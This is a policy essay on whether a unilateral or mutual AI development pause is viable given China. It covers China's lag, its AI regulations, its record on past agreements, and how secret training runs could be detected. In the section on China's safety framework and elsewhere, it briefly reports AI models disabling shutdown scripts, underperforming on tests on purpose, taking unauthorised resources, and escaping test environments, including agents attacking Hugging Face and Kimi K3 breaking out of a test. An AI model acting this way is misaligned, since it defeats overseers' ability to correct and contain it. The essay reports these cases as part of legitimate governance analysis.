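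A pause would have a weaker effect of this kind at first, because existing models would stay in use and Chinese developers could keep distilling them until they caught up. It would slow them most when they tried to move ahead, since they would then have no better models to copy.

### A pause of six months or of two years

The United States could have paused alone for six months in 2023 and kept a comfortable lead, but doing so in 2026 would be a gamble. The more careful estimates of China's lag range from four to nine months. If Chinese developers kept up their present speed through a six-month American pause, they would finish somewhere between two months ahead and three months behind. The most likely result is that they would draw level, and a long Chinese lead is very unlikely. The pause would be much safer if American companies stopped Chinese developers from distilling their models before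 it began.

On any of these estimates, a two-year pause would outlast the American lead. Even if Chinese developers lost all foreign help when the pause began, they would reach the present American level within about 14 months and have ten months left to go further. With continued help, they could have 15 to 20 months left. Only a lead at the very top of the range Anthropic hopes for would last two years, and no American developer has one. Premise 3 therefore holds for a long unilateral pause but is doubtful for a short one.

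If American developers lost the lead, they could probably catch up within months, unless being ahead for those months was enough to decide the contest. They would still have most of the world's AI chips, and they could download and build on the best Chinese models as long as Chinese companies kept publishing them.

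## What China already requires of its own developers

Another answer to the China objection is that China regulates AI more tightly than the United States does, so Chinese companies would not be free to race ahead while American companies paused. The claim about regulation is largely true for chatbots. A Chinese company must go through state checks before offering one to the public, whereas American companies mostly decide for themselves when to release a model. But restricting the release of chatbots does not by itself stop companies from training the most powerful models they can.

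### Rules for services to the public

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, thirteen days after the pause letter came out. The draft does not mention the letter or the loss of control that its signatories feared. The rules, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, required companies to ensure that their models' output reflected the "Socialist Core Values" and was "true and accurate". No company could have guaranteed accuracy, because language models sometimes invent facts. If a model produced forbidden content, the company had three months to retrain it to prevent a recurrence. Companies that committed serious violations or refused to correct them faced a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and the suspension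 of their service, which would hurt a large developer far more than the fine.

The CAC and six other departments issued the final version on 10 July, and it took effect on 15 August. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* reproduces an English translation. TAGAlliances (2023), a network of professional firms, found the final version softer and friendlier to business than the draft. Companies must take effective measures to improve accuracy, but no longer have to guarantee it. The final version also drops the draft's three-month deadline and fixed fines. A company that finds its model producing illegal content must still stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

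The important change for a pause is in Article 2, which exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The April draft had applied, at least in English translation, to "research, development, and use" of generative AI products. The Chinese sentence can also be read as covering only research for a public service, so the CAC may have been clarifying its rule more than relaxing it. Under either reading, a laboratory that trains a model and uses it only internally has no obligations to the CAC under these measures.

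Before launching a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, a company must also file its algorithm with the CAC, describing what the system does and how, and submit a security assessment. Regulators treat most chatbots as able to do both. The filing works much like a licence, because companies wait for it to go through before they launch. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, two weeks after the measures took effect. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the filing, so the process doesn't stop companies from launching products.

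The assessment follows *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical standard that TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued in February 2024. A national standard based on it followed in 2025. Under the 2024 text, a company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, sample at least 1,000 of them, and show that at least 90% of the model's answers are acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss politics or history at all.

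Most of the 31 risks concern what a model writes, such as calls for subversion, discriminatory remarks or other people's private data. TC260 also advised companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help someone make biological weapons, but it set no test for any of these.

Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, pictures, sound and video with both a visible mark and hidden data in the file. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC sanctioned the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI in 2026 for breaking the labelling rules. Both apps belong to ByteDance, one of the country's largest AI developers.

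The most recent of these rules, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a person, such as AI companions. In its December 2025 draft, the CAC proposed that providers remind users they were talking to a machine, suggest a break after two hours, and have a human take over when a user threatened suicide. A company could meet these requirements however capable its model was.

### The safety framework and loss of control

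Chinese officials have dealt with loss of control mainly in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 published the first version on 9 September 2024, and its official English text is available as SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). TC260 wrote that it could not rule out that future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. A year later, it added that a sudden leap in intelligence might precede this behavior and made "preventing loss of control" one of the framework's principles, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports.

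TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, and describes some of these dangers as already present. It says that signs of recursive self-improvement have appeared, and warns that AI may outrun people's ability to foresee and control it. It also warns that models may take permissions and resources without authorisation, hide their real abilities and deceive the people who test them. It cites industry reports of models that disabled their shutdown scripts, deliberately did worse in tests, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. The last of these sounds very much like the attack on Hugging Face, although the framework names no company.

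So the people who draft China's AI standards worry about much the same things as Amodei. But in the same document, TC260 calls promoting innovation the "first priority", in a sentence that also puts equal emphasis on development and security. Guo, the Foreign Ministry spokesman, told reporters that Beijing gives the two equal emphasis, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). TC260 also lists foreign export controls among the safety risks of AI, because they can cut off China's supply of chips and software.

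The framework is guidance and isn't legally binding. But Wen Yuheng, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in a state television interview that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). The framework has become more practical with each edition. Its appendices now include five levels of risk and a plan for managing AI agents, according to a commentary in OhmyNews, a Korean news site. Under the plan, each agent gets an identity and only the permissions it needs, and a human approves its high-risk actions.

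China's testing is less advanced than its warnings. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes Li Yangchun, of a Chinese cyberspace research institute, describing the intended system, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. It also quotes Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, saying that models urgently need regular professional tests of their safety guardrails and tests for contaminated training data. The authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models only in July 2026, as Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. It addresses concerns including data leaks and hallucinations, which are far less alarming than a model that resists being switched off.

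### One model from training to release

If a company in Beijing trains a model with ten times the compute of its last one, none of the rules above requires it to tell anyone about the run, disclose the run's size or wait for permission. Its engineers can then use the model for as long as they like, including to write the code for the next one. The CAC has no formal chance to stop the model until the company wants to offer it to the public.

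| Stage | What the company must do | Where the state can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Use lawful data, if the model will later serve the public | No approval needed |
| Internal use | Nothing under the generative AI measures | No approval needed |
| Public launch | Pass the tests, submit the assessment, file the algorithm | The CAC can hold up the filing |
| After launch | Label content, remove what is illegal, report violations | Regulators can suspend the service |
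| Transfer abroad | Register covered exports with the Commerce Ministry | The ministry could refuse a licence under an October 2026 draft |

A pause would have to apply during training, when Chinese law provides no point at which to stop a developer. Some of the dangers also arise before public launch. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, and if the same thing happened in a Beijing laboratory, the CAC might never have heard of the model responsible.

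A company that can't launch a model at home has less reason to spend heavily on training it. But it could still sell the model abroad or use it in its own research. If the model was good at AI research, using it that way might be worth more than the sales.

American rules are not obviously weaker on this point. California's SB 53 requires safety policies, with penalties of up to $1 million according to Mills, and China's public-service rules have no equivalent requirement. Neither country's rules limit how much compute a company may use for training, so although China regulates chatbots more tightly, the two countries' rules for the most capable models are much closer.

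### Agents, exports and a possible law

In May 2026, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents. It lists "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Users are supposed to keep the final decision. Officials are also drafting a mandatory national safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world (The Standard, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). Unlike Amodei, Beijing has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies.

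The first Chinese thresholds for frontier models came from the Commerce Ministry, in a draft list of export controls of 16 October 2026. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export the core technology of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

1. The company used at least 10^26 FLOP to train it.
2. It has at least two trillion parameters.
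3. It ranks among the world's top ten on a public measure such as performance, usage or training efficiency.

No released Chinese model is thought to meet the first condition. The largest took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is a fifth of the threshold but twenty times the cap that Scher and colleagues propose for a mutual halt. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, meet the second condition.

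Other technologies on the list could not leave China at all. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* mentions AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, escaping from sandboxes (closed test environments) and copying itself. The ministry's spokesperson said one reason was to keep AI "under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

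These are close to the definitions that a pause agreement would need, but the draft applies only to technology that leaves the country. A company could train a model that met all three conditions and could copy itself without violating the draft, as long as it kept the model in China. The draft also exempts technology that is already public, which ChinaTalk sees as an incentive for companies to rush out large models before the rule becomes final.

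Broader legislation may follow. In November, an official said that planned laws would cover data, computing power and algorithms, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). The reports give no date for the laws and no figures. A law on computing power could limit training runs, but China is short of chips, so the law could just as well be about how to allocate them.

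### "AI Plus"

While regulators were writing these rules, the State Council, China's cabinet, was urging the whole economy to use more AI. Its "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025 aims for more than 70% penetration of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The initiative covers science, industry, consumption, public services and government. In it, the State Council also promises better basic models and more computing power.

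Most of this could continue during a pause, since factories and hospitals could go on adopting existing models. A pause would therefore disrupt Beijing's plans less than those of a government whose main aim was to build superintelligence first. It would still disrupt them somewhat, because officials with adoption targets will want better models, and the State Council has told them that better models are coming.

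### What the companies publish and promise

In May 2024, the Beijing company Zhipu, now called Z.AI, was the only Chinese developer among the sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Zhipu therefore promised to stop under certain conditions, although each company chooses its own conditions and nobody can enforce them. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments on matters such as safety teams and red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses).

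The most thorough Chinese testing published by mid-2025 came from a state-backed institute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July of that year, it reported testing Chinese and foreign models for deception, self-replication, and help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It concluded that none had crossed its red lines, but the models it tested are now well behind the frontier. DeepSeek included a safety evaluation in the R1 paper that *Nature* published that September. It dealt mostly with harmful answers and users' attempts to trick the model into giving them.

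Companies have since begun to hold back some capabilities. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest Qwen model without the weights. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models' cyber ability, and soon their biological ability, would reach the point "where it's actually possible to do harm".

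The companies may have been preparing for the export ban, and Alibaba can also charge more easily for a model that nobody can download. But Z.AI reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it released the weights in August, two months before the Commerce Ministry published its draft, so the draft can't explain all of this caution. The companies also don't find every problem themselves. Kimi K3 broke out of a British AI Security Institute test that summer, a month after Moonshot released the model.

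### Whether the state can stop them, and whether it wants to

The Chinese government could almost certainly stop its best-known developers from training larger models. It has stopped private companies in other ways. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore, but a Chinese security review led to the sale being reversed. Regulators also approved no new video games between July 2021 and April 2022. The government can act quickly, too. The Commerce Ministry's list of export controls was still a draft in October, but the duty to register exports of the listed technologies began on the day it was announced. Within weeks, several large developers were releasing models with weaker offensive abilities.

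China's present rules don't limit training, so a halt would require a new order. Some developers would be harder to control than others. Chinese inspectors cannot easily visit a data centre in Thailand where a Chinese company rents chips. The measures on public services don't cover military laboratories, whose obedience would depend on the party leadership.

The government has shown very little sign of wanting to use this power. It softened its first rules within three months, exempted research on systems not offered to the public, and put innovation first in the document that contains its clearest warning about losing control of AI. It has never capped training compute. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia thinks Beijing regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China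 agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

Chinese regulation therefore gives almost no protection if the United States pauses alone. The same evidence is more encouraging for a mutual pause. China has not limited training on its own, but it might do so in return for an American limit, and if it signed an agreement, it would have the means to make its largest companies comply.

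## How China has kept earlier agreements and norms

Beijing's power to make companies comply matters only if it chooses to use that power and keeps its own commitments. Four episodes give some evidence on both points. They resemble an AI pause because in each one somebody in China was asked to give up something valuable and had a reason to cheat, and outsiders had at least some chance of noticing. Critics of Beijing more often bring up Hong Kong, whose autonomy China had promised Britain to preserve until 2047. Hong Kong is fair evidence about Beijing's promises in general, but it is less like an AI pause because China gave up no technology there and had nothing to hide from inspectors.

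### The return of a banned gas

CFC-11, a gas that factories once used to make insulating foam, damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out such chemicals, required developing countries to stop producing it by 2010. China joined in 1991, received money for the transition from a fund that richer countries pay into, and reported that it had met the deadline.

In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reported that the gas was disappearing from the air only about half as fast as it had before 2013. According to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*, emissions in 2014–2016 were 25% above their 2002–2012 average. The team worked this out from measurements at remote sites around the world, using a simple balance:

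emissions in a year = amount destroyed in the air that year + change in the total amount in the air

The air holds roughly 5,000 gigagrams of CFC-11 (a gigagram is 1,000 tonnes), and sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys about 2% of it, or 100 gigagrams, each year. If the total falls by only 50 gigagrams in a year, emissions must have replaced the other 50, and if it falls by only 25, emissions were 75. Some emissions are normal because old foam and refrigerators leak CFC-11, but without new production they should shrink every year.

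This calculation shows that somebody is probably cheating, but not where. To find out, researchers used two stations downwind of China, one in South Korea and one in Japan. When polluted air arrived with extra CFC-11 in it, they used wind data to trace it back to its source. They attributed at least 40% to 60% of the global rise to eastern mainland China, mostly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature's 18 February 2021* (2021) gives the figures before, during and after the rise, in gigagrams a year:

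| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| The years of high emissions, from 2014 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Eastern China accounts for about 60% of the fall, give or take 30 percentage points. Nobody has established where the rest occurred, because few stations cover Africa, South America or the rest of Asia.

In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaigning group, looked for those responsible. It obtained evidence that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces were using CFC-11, and traders told its investigators that most of the country's foam industry used the gas because it was better and cheaper. The group's explanation for the timing, as described in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024), is that China tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings in 2012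 and began phasing out a legal substitute for CFC-11 in 2013, which drove up the substitute's price.

So firms committed the breach, and none of this evidence suggests that the government ordered it. But the government policed them badly. Regulators closely watched about fifty large chemical producers and paid much less attention to the many small foam companies, which bought the gas already mixed into other ingredients. China Daily reports that between 2010 and mid-2018 the authorities uncovered 14 cases involving CFC-11 and seized 84 tonnes of it. That is tiny compared with the extra 7,000 or 8,000 tonnes a year escaping from eastern China alone, but it means officials probably knew before the scientists published that some firms had gone back to using the gas.

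China's first public response came at a treaty meeting in July 2018, where its delegate asked the other countries to condemn EIA's "baseless accusations". By November, Yang reports, China was admitting that its system for monitoring such chemicals was "extremely weak". Inspectors visited 1,172 companies that autumn. *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which the Chinese government wrote and the UN Environment Programme published, describes three secret plants that the authorities destroyed, one of them behind a seafood workshop. The government also sent teams to all 16 plants that produced the main raw material as a by-product, and kept inspectors on site every day for months.

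The punishments were mild at first. Six companies paid fines totaling 1.4 million yuan (about $200,000). In the country's first criminal verdict of this kind, a court in Zhejiang sentenced a factory boss to ten months in jail for buying and using 849.5 tonnes of CFC-11, according to China Daily. Beijing raised the penalties substantially in 2024.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, credit the fall in emissions mainly to enforcement in China and elsewhere. They rule out the pandemic as a cause because it came too late. They estimate unreported production worldwide at 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year, but note that Chinese inspectors found only about 43 tonnes of the gas at the three plants. Most of the illegal producers were presumably never caught and stopped when production became dangerous.

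It is encouraging for a pause that foreign scientists could confirm the result without relying on Chinese figures. Beijing should also find the large AI developers easier to supervise than the foam workshops, because they are more like the fifty chemical producers. It is discouraging, though, that emissions rose from 2013 and the world learned of it only in 2018. Although the ozone layer could tolerate five years of cheating, an AI agreement might not. Yang reports that unexpected emissions of another controlled gas, HFC-23, have brought China under suspicion again since 2022.

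### The promise about commercial hacking

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by computer to benefit its own companies. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage, so stealing the design of an American missile for the Chinese army would not have broken it. The United States had put pressure on China beforehand by charging five Chinese army officers in 2014 with hacking American companies and by letting it be known, in the weeks before Xi's visit, that it was preparing sanctions.

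Chinese hacking of companies did decline. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that the number of network break-ins it attributed to groups based in China had fallen by about 90% in two years. But 13 such groups were still breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement. CrowdStrike, another security company, saw hackers it linked to the Chinese government attack American technology and drug companies starting the day after the agreement was announced.

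The cause of the decline is harder to establish, because by FireEye's count it began in mid-2014, more than a year before Xi made his promise. The indictments and the threat of sanctions may explain part of it. Xi was also reorganising the army and punishing corruption, which made it riskier for officers to hack for private clients. The work may also have moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more careful, in which case security companies counted fewer break-ins partly because they missed more of them. The agreement may have reinforced a change already under way, but the figures can't show how much it added.

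In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was violating the commitment. The following month American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and the firms that manage other companies' computer networks. The prosecutors alleged that the men had worked with China's Ministry of State Security, and the deputy attorney general called the campaign a violation of China's promise. Beijing denied the accusations.

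The indictment described attacks on network-management firms from about 2014 onwards, with no pause after the agreement. If it is accurate, at least one group connected to the ministry never stopped. That would weaken the explanation some observers gave for the relapse, which was that the trade war that began in 2018 left Beijing with less reason to please Washington.

The wording the two governments agreed on also made it hard to separate the state's conduct from that of private hackers. In 2017 American prosecutors charged three people at a security firm in Guangzhou with stealing from companies including Siemens, but did not accuse the Chinese government in the indictment. A government that hires contractors can say that it did not "knowingly support" what they did on the side. The 2018 charges are more serious because they concern an arm of the state.

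American investigators eventually named the suspects and their alleged employer, so the hacking was detectable. But the agreement set no penalty for a breach, and the men charged were in China, where American police could not arrest them.

### Nuclear tests

The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992 and stopped without waiting for China. China tested seven more times between October 1993 and July 1996, then announced a moratorium and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. It therefore behaved as the objectors predict while the United States was pausing alone, but it joined a ban meant to cover every country.

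When China joined the test ban, it had carried out 45 tests, against more than a thousand by the United States, so the ban preserved an American advantage in test data. This is a counterexample to Goldstein and Salib's prediction that China would refuse a deal that kept it second, but only a partial one, because the ban did not stop China from building more warheads. The Pentagon estimates that China has over 600 warheads and could have more than 1,000 by 2030, according to National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020*.

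Neither China nor the United States has ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never come into force, so nobody has a right to inspect a suspected test site. Compliance is voluntary, but a global network of stations monitors for explosions.

In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said China hid this activity by "decoupling", which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports the evidence his colleague Christopher Yeaw gave eleven days later. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event, which Yeaw placed about 450 miles away at Lop Nur,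 China's test site. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion.

Seismologists were less sure. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that looks for nuclear tests, told NPR that the ratios between different seismic waves were consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, and he thought a natural event was still possible. The organisation that runs the monitoring network said the station had picked up two very small events, 12 seconds apart, and that nobody could confidently determine their cause from this data alone. China called the accusation groundless and said Washington wanted a pretext to resume its own tests.

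A common rule of thumb for explosions in hard rock shows why such a small signal is hard to interpret:

magnitude ≈ 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to a yield of about five tons of TNT if the device was packed tightly into the rock. Decoupling can weaken the signal so much that an explosion of several hundred tons would look the same. The signal could therefore have come from a small earthquake, a trivial explosion or a militarily useful test. An explosion of many kilotons would be much harder to hide. The network detected all six of North Korea's tests, including the first, which was smaller than a kiloton, and it has found no sign of a large Chinese test since 1996.

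The United States and China may disagree about what China promised. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at Middlebury College, points out in NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026) that the treaty does not define an explosion. He thinks China and Russia may read it as allowing small nuclear chain reactions. The United States holds that any chain reaction counts, and American scientists stop short of one in their own underground experiments. If Lewis is right, Chinese officials could have approved a very small test and sincerely believed they were keeping the treaty, though they could hardly have believed this about a test with a yield of several hundred tons.

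If the accusation is true, the state broke its own commitment, since no private firm could be to blame. American officials have a motive to make the accusation, because Trump has said that the United States will restart testing and has cited his rivals' conduct as the reason, but they may also have intelligence that they haven't released. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives underground to learn how to detect low-yield tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). The administration has also been raising its suspicions with Beijing in confidential talks, according to a Wall Street Journal story quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026).

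### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos whose genes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. No treaty binding China prohibited this. Most scientists in the field agreed that it was far too early to try, and Chinese guidelines from 2003 barred researchers from implanting edited embryos but set no penalties.

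The authorities stopped his work within days. An official investigation concluded that he had deliberately evaded supervision and used a forged ethics approval. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Two of his colleagues received lighter sentences. The legislature then made implanting edited embryos a crime in its own right, punishable by up to seven years in prison in serious cases. In 2024 the government issued guidelines prohibiting such clinical research.

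Officials had a strong incentive to present He as a lone offender. The news site STAT reported that documents from his project listed public bodies among its funders, so the state's supervision was probably worse than the official account suggests. A journalist, rather than regulators, found the trial in a public registry, and He then announced the births himself, so a more discreet scientist might have continued for years.

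Once the work was public, though, Beijing enforced an international norm that no treaty required it to enforce, against a scientist it could have celebrated as a pioneer. This is good evidence that the state can stop researchers when it wants to, but much weaker evidence that it would give up a strategic technology, because gene-edited babies offered China little power or money and a lot of embarrassment.

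### The Soviet Union's secret weapons, and Western departures

The best precedent for the objection is the Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 and was one of the three governments that kept its official texts. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed germ weapons on a huge scale and eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

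In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the truth, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some distinguished American scientists found that explanation plausible. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to settle the matter. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992, about twenty years after the Soviet Union had signed the convention.

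The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, cheated on it at once and got away with it for most of two decades. The case also weakens whistleblowing, one of the safeguards Scher and colleagues propose relying on in part, because thousands of people worked in Biopreparat, the Soviet germ weapons programme, for fifteen years before a senior insider reached the West. Supporters of a verified pause can fairly reply that the convention provided no routine inspections. A germ laboratory is also easier to disguise than a very large data centre, although detecting secret training has its own difficulties.

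Western governments have also left agreements or failed to keep them. The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. It left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, which the treaty allowed with six months' notice. It also missed its final treaty deadline of 2012 for destroying its chemical weapons and finished only in 2023. These cases give Chinese officials grounds to ask whether Washington would honor a pause, particularly after a change of president, though none of them resembles Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program.

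### Promises, detection and interest

In the ozone and test-ban cases, China's promise stayed the same while the chance of detection varied, and compliance followed detection more closely than it followed the promise. CFC-11 was just as illegal in 2015 as in 2019, but emissions fell only after scientists and campaigners exposed them. The test ban covers small explosions as well as large ones. China has apparently conducted no large tests, which the monitoring network would catch, and the dispute is entirely about small ones, which it might miss.

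The hacking case shows that detection is not enough. American investigators caught Chinese hackers before and after 2015, but China held back most when it expected sanctions. China also complied more readily where it gave up little. It had legal substitutes for CFC-11, and it can maintain its warheads with computer simulations instead of new tests. Stolen trade secrets were worth a great deal to Chinese industry, and China's promise not to steal them has the worst record of the four.

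These cases support only cautious conclusions, because anyone can look back at a promise China kept and decide that keeping it must have been in China's interest. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of China's interests from the effect of possible detection, and any undetected cheating is missing from the record. The gains from cheating were also much smaller than a decisive strategic advantage; a foam maker that used CFC-11, for example, only saved some money.

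Given this record, the United States would be unwise to rely on China's signature alone, but the record doesn't show that China would cheat on any pause. It suggests that China would be most likely to comply if other governments could detect a breach quickly and penalize it, and if China had something to lose from the agreement's collapse.

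## Whether a secret training run could be detected

Jason Matheny told senators in 2023 that it was "close to impossible" to broker an international pause that anyone could verify. If that is still true, a mutual pause would depend on China's word alone, and China's record doesn't justify that much trust. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), written by a team mostly from RAND, the institute Matheny headed, is more hopeful. It describes six largely independent ways for states to check each other's large-scale AI work. Three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviewees and spies), and the other three rely on technology, much of which engineers have yet to build or test.

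### What a large training run needs

Verifiers would concentrate on chips, which are easier to trace than data or algorithms and have fewer other uses than electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) counts fewer than twenty plants that make the most advanced chips. These plants need rare lithography machines, which print the circuits. By tracking these machines, governments could probably, for some years, prevent anyone from setting up a secret plant.

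Thousands of chips also need a building, a large electricity supply and cooling equipment, and many people will know about them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 publicly credited contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. The companies' credits probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres.

How conspicuous a secret run would be depends on its size, which anyone can estimate by rearranging the formula for training compute:

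chips needed = training compute ÷ (operations per second that each chip sustains × seconds available)

Suppose that a government hides a cluster of Nvidia H100s and gives itself six months, or about 15.8 million seconds. An H100 sustains roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, so it would perform about 6.3 × 10^21 in that time. With its share of the servers, networking and cooling, it draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip, this gives:

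| Training compute (FLOP) | For comparison | Chips | Power | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Cap proposed by Scher and colleagues | 160 | 0.2 MW | $5 million |
| 4 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-R1 | 630 | 0.9 MW | $20 million |
| 2 × 10^25 | Largest released Chinese model, October 2026 | 3,200 | 4.4 MW | $100 million |
| 10^26 | Threshold in China's draft export rules | 16,000 | 22 MW | $500 million |
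| 10^27 | Ten times that threshold | 160,000 | 220 MW | $5 billion |

The smallest of these clusters would fit in one room and use about as much power as 180 American homes, so nobody would find it by looking for a data centre. The 16,000-chip cluster would use as much power as a town. With newer chips, both could be smaller.

Baker and colleagues designed their methods to catch thousands of chips running for several months, so the clusters of 160 and 630 chips are too small for them to detect. This is a problem for the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, because a lower cap on training is easier to break undetected. Their limit of sixteen H100s outside a monitored site would solve much of this problem if inspectors could enforce it, because sixteen chips would take about five years to reach the cap.

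The objectors fear a breach large enough for China to take the lead. For that, China would have to train a better model than those already in use, which would probably take more than 10^26 FLOP with present methods. So the objection depends mainly on whether China could hide 16,000 or more chips, at least in the early years of a pause.

### Counting the chips

An agreement would begin with declarations. Each country would list the data centres that house its AI chips, with the number of chips in each and their owners. Inspectors would then visit and check a random sample of chips by their unique identifiers. A fairly small sample is enough to expose a shortfall:

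chance of finding a missing chip = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number of chips checked)

If 1% of the chips on the list had gone elsewhere, inspectors who checked 300 chips from the list at random would have a 95% chance of noticing, even in a very large data centre.

Sampling can't reveal chips that were never on the list. This is a serious gap because nobody keeps a central record of the millions of AI chips already sold. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024. If governments lost track of just 1% of that year's output, the missing 15,000 to 20,000 chips would be about enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in six months.

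Sales records, company accounts and interviews with the few firms that sell the chips would help to trace where they went. In China's case, the records would be worst for smuggled chips, which a full declaration would have to include. Companies would be unlikely to admit having them unless the United States promised not to punish anyone or take the chips back. China would also have reason to doubt an American declaration, because the United States has many more chips and the same percentage error would hide more of them.

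New chips are easier to follow. Inspectors could register them as they leave the fabrication plants and check periodically that they are where their owners say. Scher and Thiergart think governments would have to treat AI chips about as seriously as nuclear materials. China would need to admit inspectors to its own chip plants, which it is expanding so that foreigners can't control its supply.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

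Existing models would stay in use during a pause, so running a data centre full of AI chips would be legal. Inspectors who had counted the chips would still have to find out whether those chips were training a new model or answering users' questions. Cameras and jointly guarded gates, which American and Russian inspectors used under the START nuclear treaty, would show that nobody had moved or altered the chips, but not what the chips were computing.

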